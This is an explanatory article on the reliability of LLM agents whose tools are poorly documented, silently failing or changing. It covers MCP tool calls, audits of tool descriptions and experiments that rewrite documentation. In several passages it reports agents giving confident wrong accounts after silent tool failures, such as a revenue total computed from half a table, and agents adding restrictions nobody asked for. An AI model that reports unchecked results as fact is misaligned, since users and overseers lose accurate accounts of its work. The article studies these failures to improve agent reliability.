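# Reliability of LLM agents that use poorly documented or unpredictable tools

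## How an agent calls a tool and where the call can go wrong

A large language model (LLM) produces text, so it needs other software to look up an order, pay out money or delete a file. An LLM agent is a model connected to such software, and the functions it can call are its tools. A tool may be a web API (a service that other programs call over the internet), a database query or a shell command. A program called the harness sends the model's calls to the tools, returns the results, and may retry or block a call.

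The model usually has only a short description of a tool, and the tool may not behave as described. The failures discussed here are accidental, with causes such as a vague description, a service timeout, or a recent format change. Deliberate attacks, in which someone plants malicious instructions in a tool's description or output, are a separate subject.

### One call from start to finish

Suppose an online shop uses an agent for customer service. A customer writes that a $40 kettle, part of a larger order, arrived broken. The agent should refund the $40 and email the customer to confirm. It has two tools:

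```
issue_refund    "Refund a customer's order."
    order_id    text, required
    amount      number, optional

send_email      "Send an email to a customer."
    to          text, required
    subject     text, required
    body        text, required
```

Many agents receive such definitions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which servers offer tools to agents. Under the current revision (28 July 2026), set out in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the harness asks a server for its list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and argument schema, a formal list of the arguments and their types. The harness then places these definitions in the model's input with the customer's message. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* that the description is therefore both a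 specification of the tool and part of the prompt that steers the model.

The model cannot see the code behind `issue_refund`, so it cannot check whether `amount` is in dollars or cents, or what happens if it leaves the amount out. A likely default is a refund of the whole order. The tool may also have preconditions, such as the original payment having cleared. A server's developer can put all of this in the description, but the format does not require it. In the Model Context Protocol schema, the description itself is optional.

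Next the model writes a call with the name `issue_refund`, the order number and the amount 40. The harness can check the call against the schema before sending it, but this catches few errors. It would accept either 40 or 4000, since both are numbers. If the service takes amounts in cents, the customer gets 40 cents and nobody gets an error message.

The service then carries out the call under conditions that the model cannot observe directly. A human colleague may have refunded the kettle an hour ago, or the payment system may be overloaded. The call may also have more than one side effect (a lasting change in the outside world). Besides moving money, the refund may trigger the shop's standard confirmation email, so the customer gets two emails if the agent also sends its own. In *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), the order database is likewise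 hidden, and the agent can read or change it only through tools.

The result comes back as text, such as "Refund accepted". The harness adds it to the model's input, and the model decides what to do next, in this case to write the email. "Accepted" could mean that the money has moved or that the request is waiting in a queue, and the agent can't tell which without making another call to check.

The model is also partly responsible for keeping track of earlier calls. The July revision of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions, according to its *Key Changes* (2026). A server that needs to link one call to the next therefore returns an identifier, which the model has to copy into later calls. The specification uses a shopping basket as an example and advises servers to state in the tool description how long a basket lasts, because a model without this information may try to use one that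 has expired.

### Undocumented usage and unpredictable behaviour

A tool contract is what a tool guarantees about its inputs, outputs, side effects and errors, whether or not it is written down. Two things can go wrong with the contract.

One is undocumented usage, where a correct way to call the tool exists and works every time, but the description leaves it out. The cents in the refund example are a case of this. Hasan and colleagues give the example of a real tool for historical stock prices, whose description offers a choice between a `period` argument and "start and end" but never defines start and end as arguments or gives a date format. In their scenario, users ask about a few weeks in the past and the model requests several years of prices, because `period` is the only argument it can fill in with confidence. A second version of the tool, with `start_date` and `end_date` in a stated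 format, fixes the problem without changing the model. Such gaps are common, and the same study found at least one defect in 97.1% of 856 tool descriptions.

The other is unpredictable behaviour, where the tool acts differently from one call to the next or no longer matches its description. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) sorts this behaviour by where it arises, and each kind could occur in the refund example. The service may rename `amount` without updating the description. Software between the harness and the service may drop the amount. The service may receive a valid call and time out. It may issue the refund but report it in a new format. Or the order database may show a refund that the payment system does not.

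Some of these are cases of interface drift, a change in a tool's names, schema, outputs or neighbouring tools after someone set the agent up to use it. MCP partly addresses this by letting a server notify subscribed harnesses when its list of tools changes. These notices don't cover a change in the service behind an unchanged definition, such as starting to count in cents.

The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy. A better description solves the cents problem but can't stop a service from timing out, although it can warn that timeouts happen and name the tool that shows whether a refund went through. But the agent often can't tell which problem it has. Tian and colleagues note that it has no direct way to determine whether a returned field is out of date or whether an error is temporary. If `issue_refund` returns "invalid amount", the cause could be an undocumented limit or a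 fault that began this morning.

Programmers face both problems too, but mostly while writing and testing code. A programmer who connects the shop's website to the refund service sends a trial refund, sees 40 cents arrive, and adds a line that multiplies the amount by 100. The programmer also writes a rule for handling timeouts, and the finished program applies both fixes every time. When the service changes, the code may break and need another repair.

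An agent writes its tool calls from scratch on each run. If it learns by trial and error on Monday that a tool expects amounts in cents, it starts Tuesday's run with the same tool description, unless someone has saved the lesson. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* describes a tool as a contract between a deterministic system, which gives the same output for the same input, and a non-deterministic agent. When the service is unreliable, the system's output can vary as well.

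In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta the same requests repeatedly, in 1,140 runs over 19 tasks. The models were fairly consistent in which tools they called and in what order, with a mean score of 0.87, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They were less consistent in the arguments they passed, with a score of 0.69. Some of that variation is harmless, since two emails can confirm the same refund in different words. But arguments also include units, dates and defaults, so one correct call is limited evidence that the next will be correct.

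Developers can spare the agent this rediscovery by doing what the programmer did. When Anthropic launched a web search tool, its engineers noticed that Claude kept adding "2025" to its queries, which skewed the results. They fixed this by rewriting the tool's description. They generally advise describing a tool as one would to a new colleague, spelling out the query formats and special terms that an insider takes for granted. This helps with problems the developers already know about.

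### Explicit errors and silent failures

An explicit error is a result that states that the call failed. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has two forms of it. For problems inside the tool, such as a departure date in the past, the server returns an ordinary result marked `isError: true`, with text the model can read and act on. For an unknown tool name or a malformed request, the server returns a protocol error, which the harness might not pass on to the model. MCP's *Errors*, a guide for programmers, calls this a response "the model never sees". The `isError` mark is optional, and if a server leaves it out, the harness assumes that the call succeeded.

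A silent failure is a call that returns no error even though its result is wrong or incomplete, or the call did not take effect. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of a service that holds 10,000 records and returns the first 1,000, which the agent then presents as "the records". The paper's definition requires that nothing disclose the limitation, so a result headed "1,000 of 10,000" would be incomplete but not silent. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) makes the same distinction between signalled and unsignalled failures, and its unsignalled failures include a success status returned with empty, truncated or corrupted content.

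When a tool call goes wrong, the agent often gives a confident wrong answer. In one experiment in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up correctly and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. A reader of the report would have had no reason to doubt the total.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) shows how much the error message matters. It used fault injection, which means deliberately making a tool misbehave to see how the agent responds. The six models tested, which were versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. The second figure somewhat overstates their ability to detect wrong values,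 because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded. None of the six was among the strongest models available when the study appeared in October 2026, so the size of the gap may be different for those.

In the shop, a refund could fail silently. The service returns "Refund accepted" and the agent emails the customer that the money is on its way, but a later check rejects the payment because the customer's card has expired.

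### Reads, writes and effects that are hard to undo

Looking up an order is a read, which changes nothing, while issuing a refund is a write, a call with a side effect. A faulty read does harm only through what the agent concludes or does next, and if it times out, the agent can try again. A refund that times out is harder to handle because the explicit error shows only that no reply arrived in time, not whether the money moved. Retrying may fix the problem, or it may refund the customer twice, for a total of $80.

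Repeating a call is harmless if the operation is idempotent, meaning it has the same effect whether the service carries it out once or several times. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is idempotent, but repeating a $40 payout can pay out the money twice unless the service provides a safeguard such as an idempotency key, a label sent with a write so that the service carries it out at most once.

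Writes also differ in whether anyone can undo them. The shop may be able to recover a mistaken refund by charging the customer again, but it cannot unsend an email and can only send another. The agent therefore has a reason to issue the refund first, then make a read-back (a query after a write to check whether it took effect), and only then email the customer. The read-back is also a tool call, and it can return an out-of-date answer.

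### What MCP's hints tell the harness

MCP lets a server attach hints about such properties to each tool. The March 2025 revision introduced four hints, and all four remain in the current schema.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Assumed if absent | Possible use by the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the request for confirmation |
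| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes, beyond merely adding something | true | Warn the user before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no additional effect | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside parties or systems, as a web search does | true | Treat the output with more caution |

A harness that follows the defaults will treat an unlabelled tool as one that writes, may destroy something and is unsafe to repeat. But many servers ship without hints, and harnesses differ in how strictly they apply the defaults, as the Model Context Protocol project (2026) acknowledged in a March post.

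The schema states that hints may not describe a tool's behaviour faithfully, and that harnesses should never base decisions about tool use on hints from servers they do not trust. Even an honest author can misjudge a tool or forget to update its label after a change. The March post distinguishes hints from contracts and says that where safety depends on a statement being true, something must enforce it, such as access controls or a sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a tool can reach).

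The hints are also coarser than the shop needs. Sending an email only adds something, so a server's author could fairly mark `send_email` as non-destructive, although nobody can take the email back. `idempotentHint` covers only repeated calls with the same arguments, so it would not apply if `issue_refund` had a field for the reason and the model reworded the reason on the second attempt.

### Success on average and success every time

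A shop that handles thousands of refunds needs to know how often the agent succeeds and whether it succeeds at the same request every time. The usual score, average success, is the share of all runs that end correctly. To measure consistency, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of *k* separate runs, averaged over tasks. If an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimate for that task is $\binom{c}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$, the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes.

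Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^8 scores. Suppose each handles ten kinds of request and succeeds in 90% of runs. The first has a 90% chance of success on every kind, so its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43%. The second always succeeds on nine kinds and always fails on the tenth, so its pass^8 is 90%. The shop can send the tenth kind to a human, but this wouldn't work for the first agent, which may fail on any kind of request.

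A similarly named measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It suits programming tasks in which automatic tests can pick out the attempt that worked, but not tasks such as issuing refunds, where each attempt moves real money. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a pass^k far below pass@k is a sign that success depends heavily on chance.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds, 20 times each. A run counted as a success only if the agent left the records in the right state and changed nothing else, since an agent can send the customer an acceptable message even if the refund never happened. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of runs, and its pass^20, the share of tasks on which all 20 runs succeeded, was 47.53%. For Kimi-K3 the figures were 57.37% and 17.60%, so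 the two models differed by nine points in average success and thirty points in pass^20. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once in 20 runs but solved only 10.93% every time.

Such scores are weak evidence of how an agent will perform with unreliable tools. In τ-bench, for instance, the tools respond identically to identical calls, and the variation between runs comes from the model and the simulated customer. A service that times out adds another source of variation. It also breaks the assumption that runs fail independently, because an outage at the payment provider affects every refund the agent attempts while it lasts.

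## Audits of published tools and their descriptions

Gaps in tool descriptions are easy to count because an MCP server sends its tool definitions to any program that requests them. Several research groups have collected published tools this way or from public code and checked them for faults. Their samples are often small compared with the number of tools available. The dataset in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) holds 1,328,233 tool specifications from 17 marketplaces, while the audit that scored descriptions in most detail covers 856 tools.

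### What descriptions leave out

Hasan and colleagues published that audit in February 2026. They took the tools from 103 servers that earlier benchmark studies had used. They built a six-part rubric from Anthropic's documentation and 15 other sources, including tutorials, blog posts and forum threads. Three models (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Qwen3-30B-A3B) scored every description from 1 to 5 on each part. The researchers counted a mean score below 3 as a defect.

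| Part of the rubric | What a good description contains | Tools with a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | Known constraints and cases where the tool fails | 89.8% |
| Guidelines | When and how to use the tool | 89.3% |
| Parameter explanation | What each argument means, beyond its type | 84.3% |
| Length and completeness | At least three or four sentences | 79.1% |
| Examples | One or more examples of correct use | 77.9% |
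| Purpose | What the tool does | 56.0% |

The 97.1% figure counts every tool with at least one defect in its description, so it depends on how many criteria the rubric has. Of the 856 descriptions, 376 met the criterion for stating the tool's purpose. Only 89 of those also met the criterion for guidelines, 64 of the 89 also met the one for limitations, and 26 of the 64 also explained the tool's arguments well enough.

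The rubric is strict. The three models scored the stated purpose of a tool named `airbnb_search` at 3, 2 and 3. The mean is about 2.7, so the tool counts as having an unclear purpose, although two of the three models found it passable. The paper also gives the description of `read_mail`, "Retrieves the content of a specific email," as an example of a poor one. A model can probably fetch an email from this description, but it can't tell whether doing so marks the message as read. Most tools fail on stating limitations, which only two of the 15 sources recommended. When the researchers had a model rewrite descriptions to fix the defects, agents did worse in about a sixth of the test settings.

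The three models' scores mostly agreed, though least on examples. This overall agreement makes the scores repeatable, but the models could share a bias toward long descriptions. The 56% figure for unclear purpose is probably more useful, since an agent that misunderstands what a tool is for may choose the wrong tool. Companies such as GitHub, PayPal and Microsoft maintain 23 of the servers in the sample, and those servers' scores did not differ significantly from the scores of the 80 community servers.

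A fairly detailed description can still omit what the agent needs. The description of the stock-price tool from the previous section lists the columns the tool returns, the eleven values that `period` accepts, the default of one month, and a limit on intraday data, but it doesn't explain how to enter start and end dates.

When Hasan and colleagues tried the tool, a request for a single day, 2 December 2020, returned no data because the tool needs a date range longer than zero days. Neither the original description nor the corrected one mentions this requirement, so an agent could easily conclude that no prices exist for that day.

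A second audit covers far more servers in less depth. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, collected 10,831 servers in March 2025 and used GPT-4o-mini to compare tool descriptions with the code behind them. They sorted the problems into 18 types under four dimensions of quality:

- **Accuracy:** the description matches the code. The most common defect was a wrong meaning for a parameter (3,449 cases).
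- **Functionality:** the description makes clear what the tool is for and when to use it. Repeated tool names led here (7,894), followed by confusing descriptions of the function (3,572) and missing conditions for use (2,972).
- **Information completeness:** the agent has what it needs to make the call and read the result. Missing descriptions of return values were the largest group (3,093).
- **Conciseness:** the text has no padding. The main defect was irrelevant detail (2,904).

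These counts are hard to convert into rates because the paper treats them as numbers of servers in some places and of tools in others. The largest count also needs careful interpretation, because a name such as `read_file` causes a problem only when an agent connects to two servers that both use it.

Both audits found that developers often fail to explain when to use a tool and what its arguments mean. Hasan and colleagues report these gaps far more often, probably largely because their standard is stricter. The first audit may also count a one-sentence description as a defect, while the second marks down descriptions that say too much.

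Both relied on models as judges, so a manual count is a useful check. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DOCSCHISEL*, read the documentation in 14 datasets with 24,955 tools and listed 17 kinds of information. All 14 datasets give a tool's name and function, and 13 give the names and types of its inputs. Only five describe the return values, four include usage examples and three state default values. Usage guidance and invocation constraints (conditions that must hold before a call) each appear in two. In the refund example, these gaps would leave an agent unsure what happens if it omits the amount, or whether the original payment must have cleared.

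The hand count therefore points to much the same omissions as the model-based audits. However, it mostly covers benchmarks and training sets rather than tools in daily use. It also weights each dataset equally, so one with 13 tools counts as much as one with 16,464.

### Descriptions that contradict the code

A false tool description gives a model no sign that anything is wrong, whereas the model may detect that an incomplete one is missing information. The rubric of Hasan and colleagues grades only the text, so a false description could still score well.

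*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code, across 2,214 servers written in Python. The description conflicted with the code for 1,907 tools (9.93%), and 35% of servers had at least one such tool. Another 11.3% of tools had no description. The researchers suggest that descriptions are missing because the Python software kit for MCP can take them from comments in the code, so a developer who skips the comment may publish a blank description without realising it.

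Their detector gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 each description together with the tool's code and the helper functions it calls. The researchers used one prompt to check whether the description and the code were consistent, another to check whether they were inconsistent, and a third to settle any disagreement. On 400 pairs that they checked by hand, the first prompt alone caught only 47% of the real conflicts. The second caught all of them, but about a fifth of the conflicts it flagged were false alarms. Wang and colleagues asked their model to identify problems, which resembles the second prompt, so their counts may also include many false alarms.

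With all three prompts, 8 of the 200 tools the detector flagged were consistent, and 5 of the 200 it cleared were inconsistent. If those error rates hold for the whole collection, the true conflict rate among tools with a description is about 13%.

The most common conflict, at 35.4% of cases, was a description that overstated what the code does. According to one trading tool's description, a prompt "requires explicit user approval before execution", but the code submitted the order immediately. An agent that trusted this description might place an order believing the user could still stop it. Undeclared side effects made up about a quarter of cases. For example, a tool for saving generated code to a file also changed the file's permissions.

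Servers with three or more inconsistent tools made up only 8.27% of the sample but contributed 60.3% of the conflicts. The conflict rate an agent builder faces therefore depends heavily on the choice of server and may differ from the average.

### Failures in public issue trackers

Reading descriptions and code can reveal possible faults, while public issue trackers record some of the faults that users and developers have actually encountered. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used these trackers to build a test of how well agents cope with 22 kinds of disturbance. They linked each kind to at least one report on the code-hosting site GitHub or to a published study.

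Several of the reports concern tool descriptions. The description of a tool for searching logs in Grafana's Loki database gave "1h ago" as the default start time. Agents sent that text, but the tool accepted only other formats, such as "-1h". In a tool for NetBox, which keeps inventories of computer networks, a misleading filter description led to searches that returned every record without an error. A server for the Postgres database had nine similar tools with vague descriptions, and models picked the wrong one until "do not use when" clauses were added to the descriptions. τ-bench also had a tool that searches for flights with one stop but was described as searching for "direct flights".

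Other reports involve the harness or the service. OpenAI's software kit for agents froze when two MCP servers offered tools with the same name, which is some evidence that the repeated names Wang and colleagues counted can cause failures. LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, set no time limit on requests by default, so an agent could wait forever for a reply. In another LangChain case, a malformed response from Ollama, a program for running models locally, made the tool call disappear without an error.

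Zhou and colleagues rechecked every report they cited and replaced two that did not show the failure they were cited for. They also acknowledge that the evidence for four of the 22 kinds of failure is only loosely related. The reports establish that these failures happen outside the laboratory, but not how often, because nobody knows how many calls succeeded. The reports also leave out failures that nobody noticed, and silent failures are the easiest to miss.

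Even after someone reports a fault, its cause can be hard to find. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), a taxonomy of faults from issue trackers, notes that many MCP problems cross the boundaries between the server, host application, tool and user's environment. It recommends better error messages, compatibility checks and logs of tool calls.

### How often tools change and servers fail

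An accurate description may become outdated. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, compared 120 snapshots of the official MCP registry, a public list of servers, from 30 April to 28 July 2026. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed in some way, and the description changed in 3.3%.

On a typical day, about 1.47% of entries changed. If each day's changes fell on servers at random, the share changed at least once in 30 days would be $1 - (1 - 0.0147)^{30}$, or about 36%. The measured share is a third of that because the same servers keep changing. The most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of all changes, and about three quarters never changed.

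*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examines the registry's version history up to August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address between versions. This figure is higher than Bharti's partly because it excludes servers that never published an update. Some 40.6% had made a change that kept the same identifiers, such as a rewritten description, and 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same name. Many of these changes may have been improvements, but an agent's developer might not hear about them.

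Neither study could measure the changes that matter most to an agent, because the registry holds a summary of each server, at most 100 characters long, but no tool definitions. If the refund service renamed `amount` or switched from dollars to cents, its registry entry could stay the same. The true rate of interface drift could be higher or lower than these figures.

Many published servers do not run. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) reports a test of 400 servers, drawn at random in August 2026 from the 7,258 in the registry that install through npm, the JavaScript package manager, and run on the user's own computer. Afsar tried to start each one once, without login details. Only 48.8% started and completed the opening exchange with the test program. Another 37.5% failed to do so, 13.3% needed credentials, and two packages were no longer available. Some of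 the failed servers might have worked on a second attempt. Of 24 well-known servers that Afsar picked by hand, 66.7% worked.

Hasan and colleagues audited tool descriptions from servers already used in benchmarks, so abandoned projects are unlikely to explain the high defect rates they found.

The 2,766 tools on the servers that did start had no fatal schema errors, and all but seven had a description, but 58.8% had none of MCP's hints about side effects. Shi and colleagues found a much larger share of tools without descriptions (11.3%), perhaps because they studied Python code whether or not it ran.

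Other counts also suggest high turnover. According to *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), only 8,656 of 17,630 marketplace entries were valid. The rest were unusable, including abandoned entries and placeholders. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that a scan in July 2026 found 464 working servers on the open internet, 193 of which (41.6%) could not be found three days later. Some of those may have been offline only briefly.

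A server that never starts is fairly harmless to a deployed agent, because the developer will notice the problem during installation. A server that works in testing but disappears a week later is more dangerous. So is one that stays up but fails on some calls, and a single attempt to start a server can't show how often that happens.

### From prevalence to harm

An audit can establish how common a defect is among the tools it samples, but the harm depends on how often agents use those tools, on the task, and on the model. These audits give equal weight to a tool that nobody calls and one that handles thousands of payments a day. A missing date format doesn't affect a request for last month's prices, and a strong model may guess the format correctly anyway. If the description of `issue_refund` leaves out the currency unit, an agent that guesses dollars will be right at one shop and wrong at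 another, but an audit would record the same defect for both.

Issue trackers have the opposite limitation, since they document real failures without a total to compare them with. Dividing the number of reports by the number of defective tools would not give a failure rate, because the two counts come from different populations. To measure how much a defect matters, researchers have to change the description, keep the tool, task and model the same, and compare how often the agent succeeds.

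## Experiments that change the documentation

### Removing and adding information

In their August 2026 paper, Lu and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on WorkBench, a benchmark of office tasks with 26 tools for email, calendars, data analysis and similar work. They took the 17 kinds of information from their hand count and changed one at a time, removing it if the original documentation contained it and adding it otherwise. On average, a single change moved the agent's success rate by 6.34 percentage points, up or down.

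Few kinds of information helped everywhere. With GPT-4o, adding invocation constraints raised success in data analysis, email and calendar tasks by 0.75 to 11.25 points. Marking which parameters are required raised it by 2.5 points in data analysis but lowered it by 5.61 points in email. On the data analysis tasks, the direction of the effect also differed between GPT-4o, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 12 of the 17 fields. Removing the labels on optional parameters lowered success for GPT-4o and GLM-5 but raised it by 7.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5.

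Some of these reversals may be due to chance. Lu and colleagues describe no repeat runs for this part of their study, and results can vary a lot even when the text stays the same. *SPRING-5* (Huang, 2026) compared repeated evaluations of identical tool descriptions, using a score based on the number of calls an agent needs. With the weaker of two models, the ratio between two scores was between 0.64 and 1.56 in 95% of comparisons. About one comparison in eight would have counted as an improvement by a common standard.

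Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, removed larger parts of the documentation. They chose 212 tasks from ToolBench, a collection of public web APIs, and had GPT-4 write full documentation for the tools. They tested nine models with the full text, without parameter descriptions, without descriptions of what each tool does, and with no descriptions at all. With no descriptions, GPT-4o's score fell 2.5 points, from 64.9% to 62.4%, or about five tasks. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 62.0% to 56.9%, and the largest drop among the nine models was 6.3 points.

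These losses are small, probably because the models still had the names of tools and parameters. A model can infer what `issue_refund` does from its name, but the name `amount` doesn't indicate whether the service counts in cents. For eight of the nine models, removing parameter descriptions lowered performance more than removing tool descriptions.

Huang's benchmark has 20 tools, each with one rule missing from its description. Huang chose rules that a competent engineer would not infer from the interface. The test used two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which came out in July 2026. The weaker version, luna, gave a wrong answer in 1,597 of 2,644 sessions (60%), and the stronger, sol, in 303 of 664 (46%). Luna made few mistakes when it had a hand-written description that stated the rule.

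A newer model therefore still needs documentation, although less of it. Sol worked out four of the 20 tools from the incomplete text well enough that they no longer served as a test. Huang selected these gaps for their difficulty, so the error rates don't apply to tools in general. Together with the ToolBench results, the error rates suggest that the harm from incomplete documentation depends mostly on whether the model can guess what is missing.

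The order-lookup tool in τ-bench, the customer-service test from the first section, has a one-sentence warning in its documentation that order numbers begin with "#". When Huang deleted the warning and its example, the agent's call count rose from the ideal number to 17.4 times that number. This count treats each wrong answer as 25 calls, so the increase mostly reflects failed tasks.

### Wrong information and wrong arguments

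A different team, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, studied the arguments that agents pass to tools. From transcripts of ToolLLaMA, a model trained to use tools, they identified five kinds of error. In the refund example, these would be:

- **Missing information:** the agent leaves out the amount, although the customer wants only part of the order refunded.
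- **Redundant information:** the agent adds a restriction nobody asked for, such as a limit on how many orders a search returns.
- **Hallucinated name:** the agent passes `refund_amount`, which the tool does not have.
- **Task deviation:** the agent passes the number of a different order.
- **Specification mismatch:** the agent writes "forty dollars" where the tool expects a number.

The researchers then collected 600 transcripts from each of four models, altered the documentation in six ways, and checked whether the models still passed the same arguments. The table gives the share of cases with a task deviation.

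| Change to the documentation | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | ToolLLaMA-v2 | Qwen2.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove descriptions of required parameters | 19.0% | 15.8% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| Remove examples | 20.5% | 18.5% | 11.5% | 17.8% |
| Insert descriptions from unrelated tools | 27.8% | 26.0% | 18.7% | 11.7% |
| Swap two parameters' descriptions | 21.5% | 19.0% | 6.5% | 8.2% |
| Change the order of the descriptions | 20.7% | 19.0% | 13.8% | 9.8% |
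| State wrong data types | 46.0% | 49.0% | 37.8% | 14.2% |

Some of these failures come from ordinary variation between runs rather than from the altered text, because the researchers compared each new run with an earlier correct run by the same model. That may explain why merely changing the order produced a failure rate of about 20% for two of the models. Wrong data types still stand out, and they also raised specification mismatches to between 20.5% and 24.0% in all four models, while no other change to the documentation produced more than 4.5%.

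All four models are now old, but newer ones still fail when the documentation contradicts itself about data types. Huang examined 121 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool calls, that neither version of GPT-5.6 could answer from the published documentation. In 50 of them, the value recommended in the description was not allowed by the declared type. In one music-search tool, `year` is declared as a whole number, but the recommended value for including every year is the word "dontcare". Leaving the argument out would have worked, but this isn't in the description.

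Agents can also find some faulty calls much harder to recover from than others. In a second experiment, *More Vulnerable than You Think* inserted a faulty call partway through a task and let the agent continue. Qwen2.5-72B lost at most 2.2 points when the call named the wrong tool, had no arguments or used a wrong argument name, but it lost 13 points when an argument had a wrong value. A likely reason is that the first three errors tend to produce an error message, while a tool may return a normal-looking result for a wrong value. GPT-4o lost at most 3.4 points from any of the four errors.

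### What happened when researchers filled every gap

After auditing the 856 descriptions, Hasan and colleagues tested whether better ones would help. They had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the descriptions of the tools in MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks in six domains. A model can't learn a tool's limits from its old description, so the researchers also ran the tools through Claude's desktop app. They gave each tool at least one task that should succeed and one that should return an error or nothing. GPT-4.1-mini then added examples and limitations from the logs of these runs.

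| Model | Success before | Success after | Average steps before | Average steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.18% | 29.44% | 5.24 | 8.08 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.91% | 25.97% | 7.78 | 14.06 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.68% | 25.25% | 7.33 | 14.79 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.58% | 21.21% | 9.46 | 6.97 |

The median gain in success was 5.85 percentage points, and the median increase in steps was 67.46%. Even the best result left about 70% of tasks unsolved, so poor descriptions were only one of the agents' problems. Across 24 combinations of model and domain, success rose in 13, fell in four and stayed the same in six, and one run could not be completed.

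The four losses are weaker evidence than the percentage suggests. Three are a difference of one task each. In the fourth, GLM-4.5 went from 15 solved web search tasks to 10, but Hasan and colleagues had replaced the benchmark's search tool because of its usage limits. They also took the "before" figures for every model except Qwen3-Next from the original MCP-Universe study. The Qwen3-Next comparison is the cleanest because they ran both halves themselves. With shortened descriptions that covered only purpose, guidelines and limitations, the model's success rate rose by a statistically significant amount and its average number of steps fell.

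There is still good reason to expect that more text can hurt, since generated text may be confusing. For the stock-price tool from the earlier sections, the new guidelines included the useful advice to set the end date one day late, but the new limitations said that a "contradiction requires disambiguation", which a model can't act on. On finance tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 40% with the original descriptions, 57.5% with the full new ones, and 67.5% with only the purpose and guidelines, though the last two results differ by only four tasks.

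Longer descriptions also take up room in the model's input, and they may lead the agent to do more checking than the task allows. A typical model failed 17 tasks despite passing at least 80% of the benchmark's checks on each, often because the agent reached the maximum number of steps.

A rewritten description can also lead an agent to call the wrong tool. One of Huang's tools searches a regional index of documents, and its original description left out that the user must have access to the region. A model added this rule correctly, using words such as "entitled" and "unauthorized". When the agent also had a tool for checking what a user may do, it called that one instead in up to 11 of about 400 calls per run. In 2,064 sessions with the original or hand-written descriptions, the agent never called a wrong tool. The problem is easy to miss because testing the tool on its own with the rewritten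 description would show only the improvement.

### Three ways to rewrite documentation automatically

*EASYTOOL* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduced EasyTool, a method that mainly condenses documentation. A model first reduces a tool's documentation to a short statement of what the tool does and a list of its functions. For each function, the model then writes a usage scenario with suitable argument values. The researchers ran the tools with these values to check the examples.

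One experiment shortened the average ToolBench document from 2,530 tokens (the word fragments that models read) to 748. On two of ToolBench's hardest sets of requests, average success rose from 15.0% to 52.8% for the then-current ChatGPT and from 46.0% to 70.0% for GPT-4. GPT-4 also judged the answers. Those models had trouble with long, cluttered text, so the gains are weak evidence about short descriptions that lack a necessary fact.

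DRAFT tries to discover facts missing from a tool's documentation by using the tool. According to *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025), a model first invents and carries out a range of uses, including unusual cases, errors and extreme parameter values. It then compares the results with the documentation to find gaps and mistakes, and rewrites the text to fix them. The cycle repeats with the new text.

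DocsChisel, the method that Lu and colleagues propose, starts from the agent's failures on real tasks. It needs a set of test requests with known correct answers, and it works through one tool at a time:

1. The agent attempts the requests with the original documentation, and the program saves the transcripts.
2. A model compares each failed transcript with the correct answer and identifies which kinds of information may have caused the failure.
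3. The model plans which of them to add, remove or reword, and writes a new version starting from the original text.
4. The agent attempts the requests again. The program keeps the new version as a candidate only if the agent does at least as well as before on a separate validation set.
5. The program records which edits helped and repeats the cycle, up to five times by default. It then picks the version with the highest validation score, or the shortest if there is a tie.

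In a test with 74 tools, DocsChisel raised the success rate by an average of 95.89% relative to the original documentation, which is close to a doubling, and by 75.15% relative to EasyTool and DRAFT. On the data analysis tasks, a GPT-4o agent with DocsChisel's documentation chose exactly the right set of tools for 93.75% of requests but completed only 56.25% of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 had rewritten that documentation. When GPT-4o rewrote it instead, the agent completed only 21.25%.

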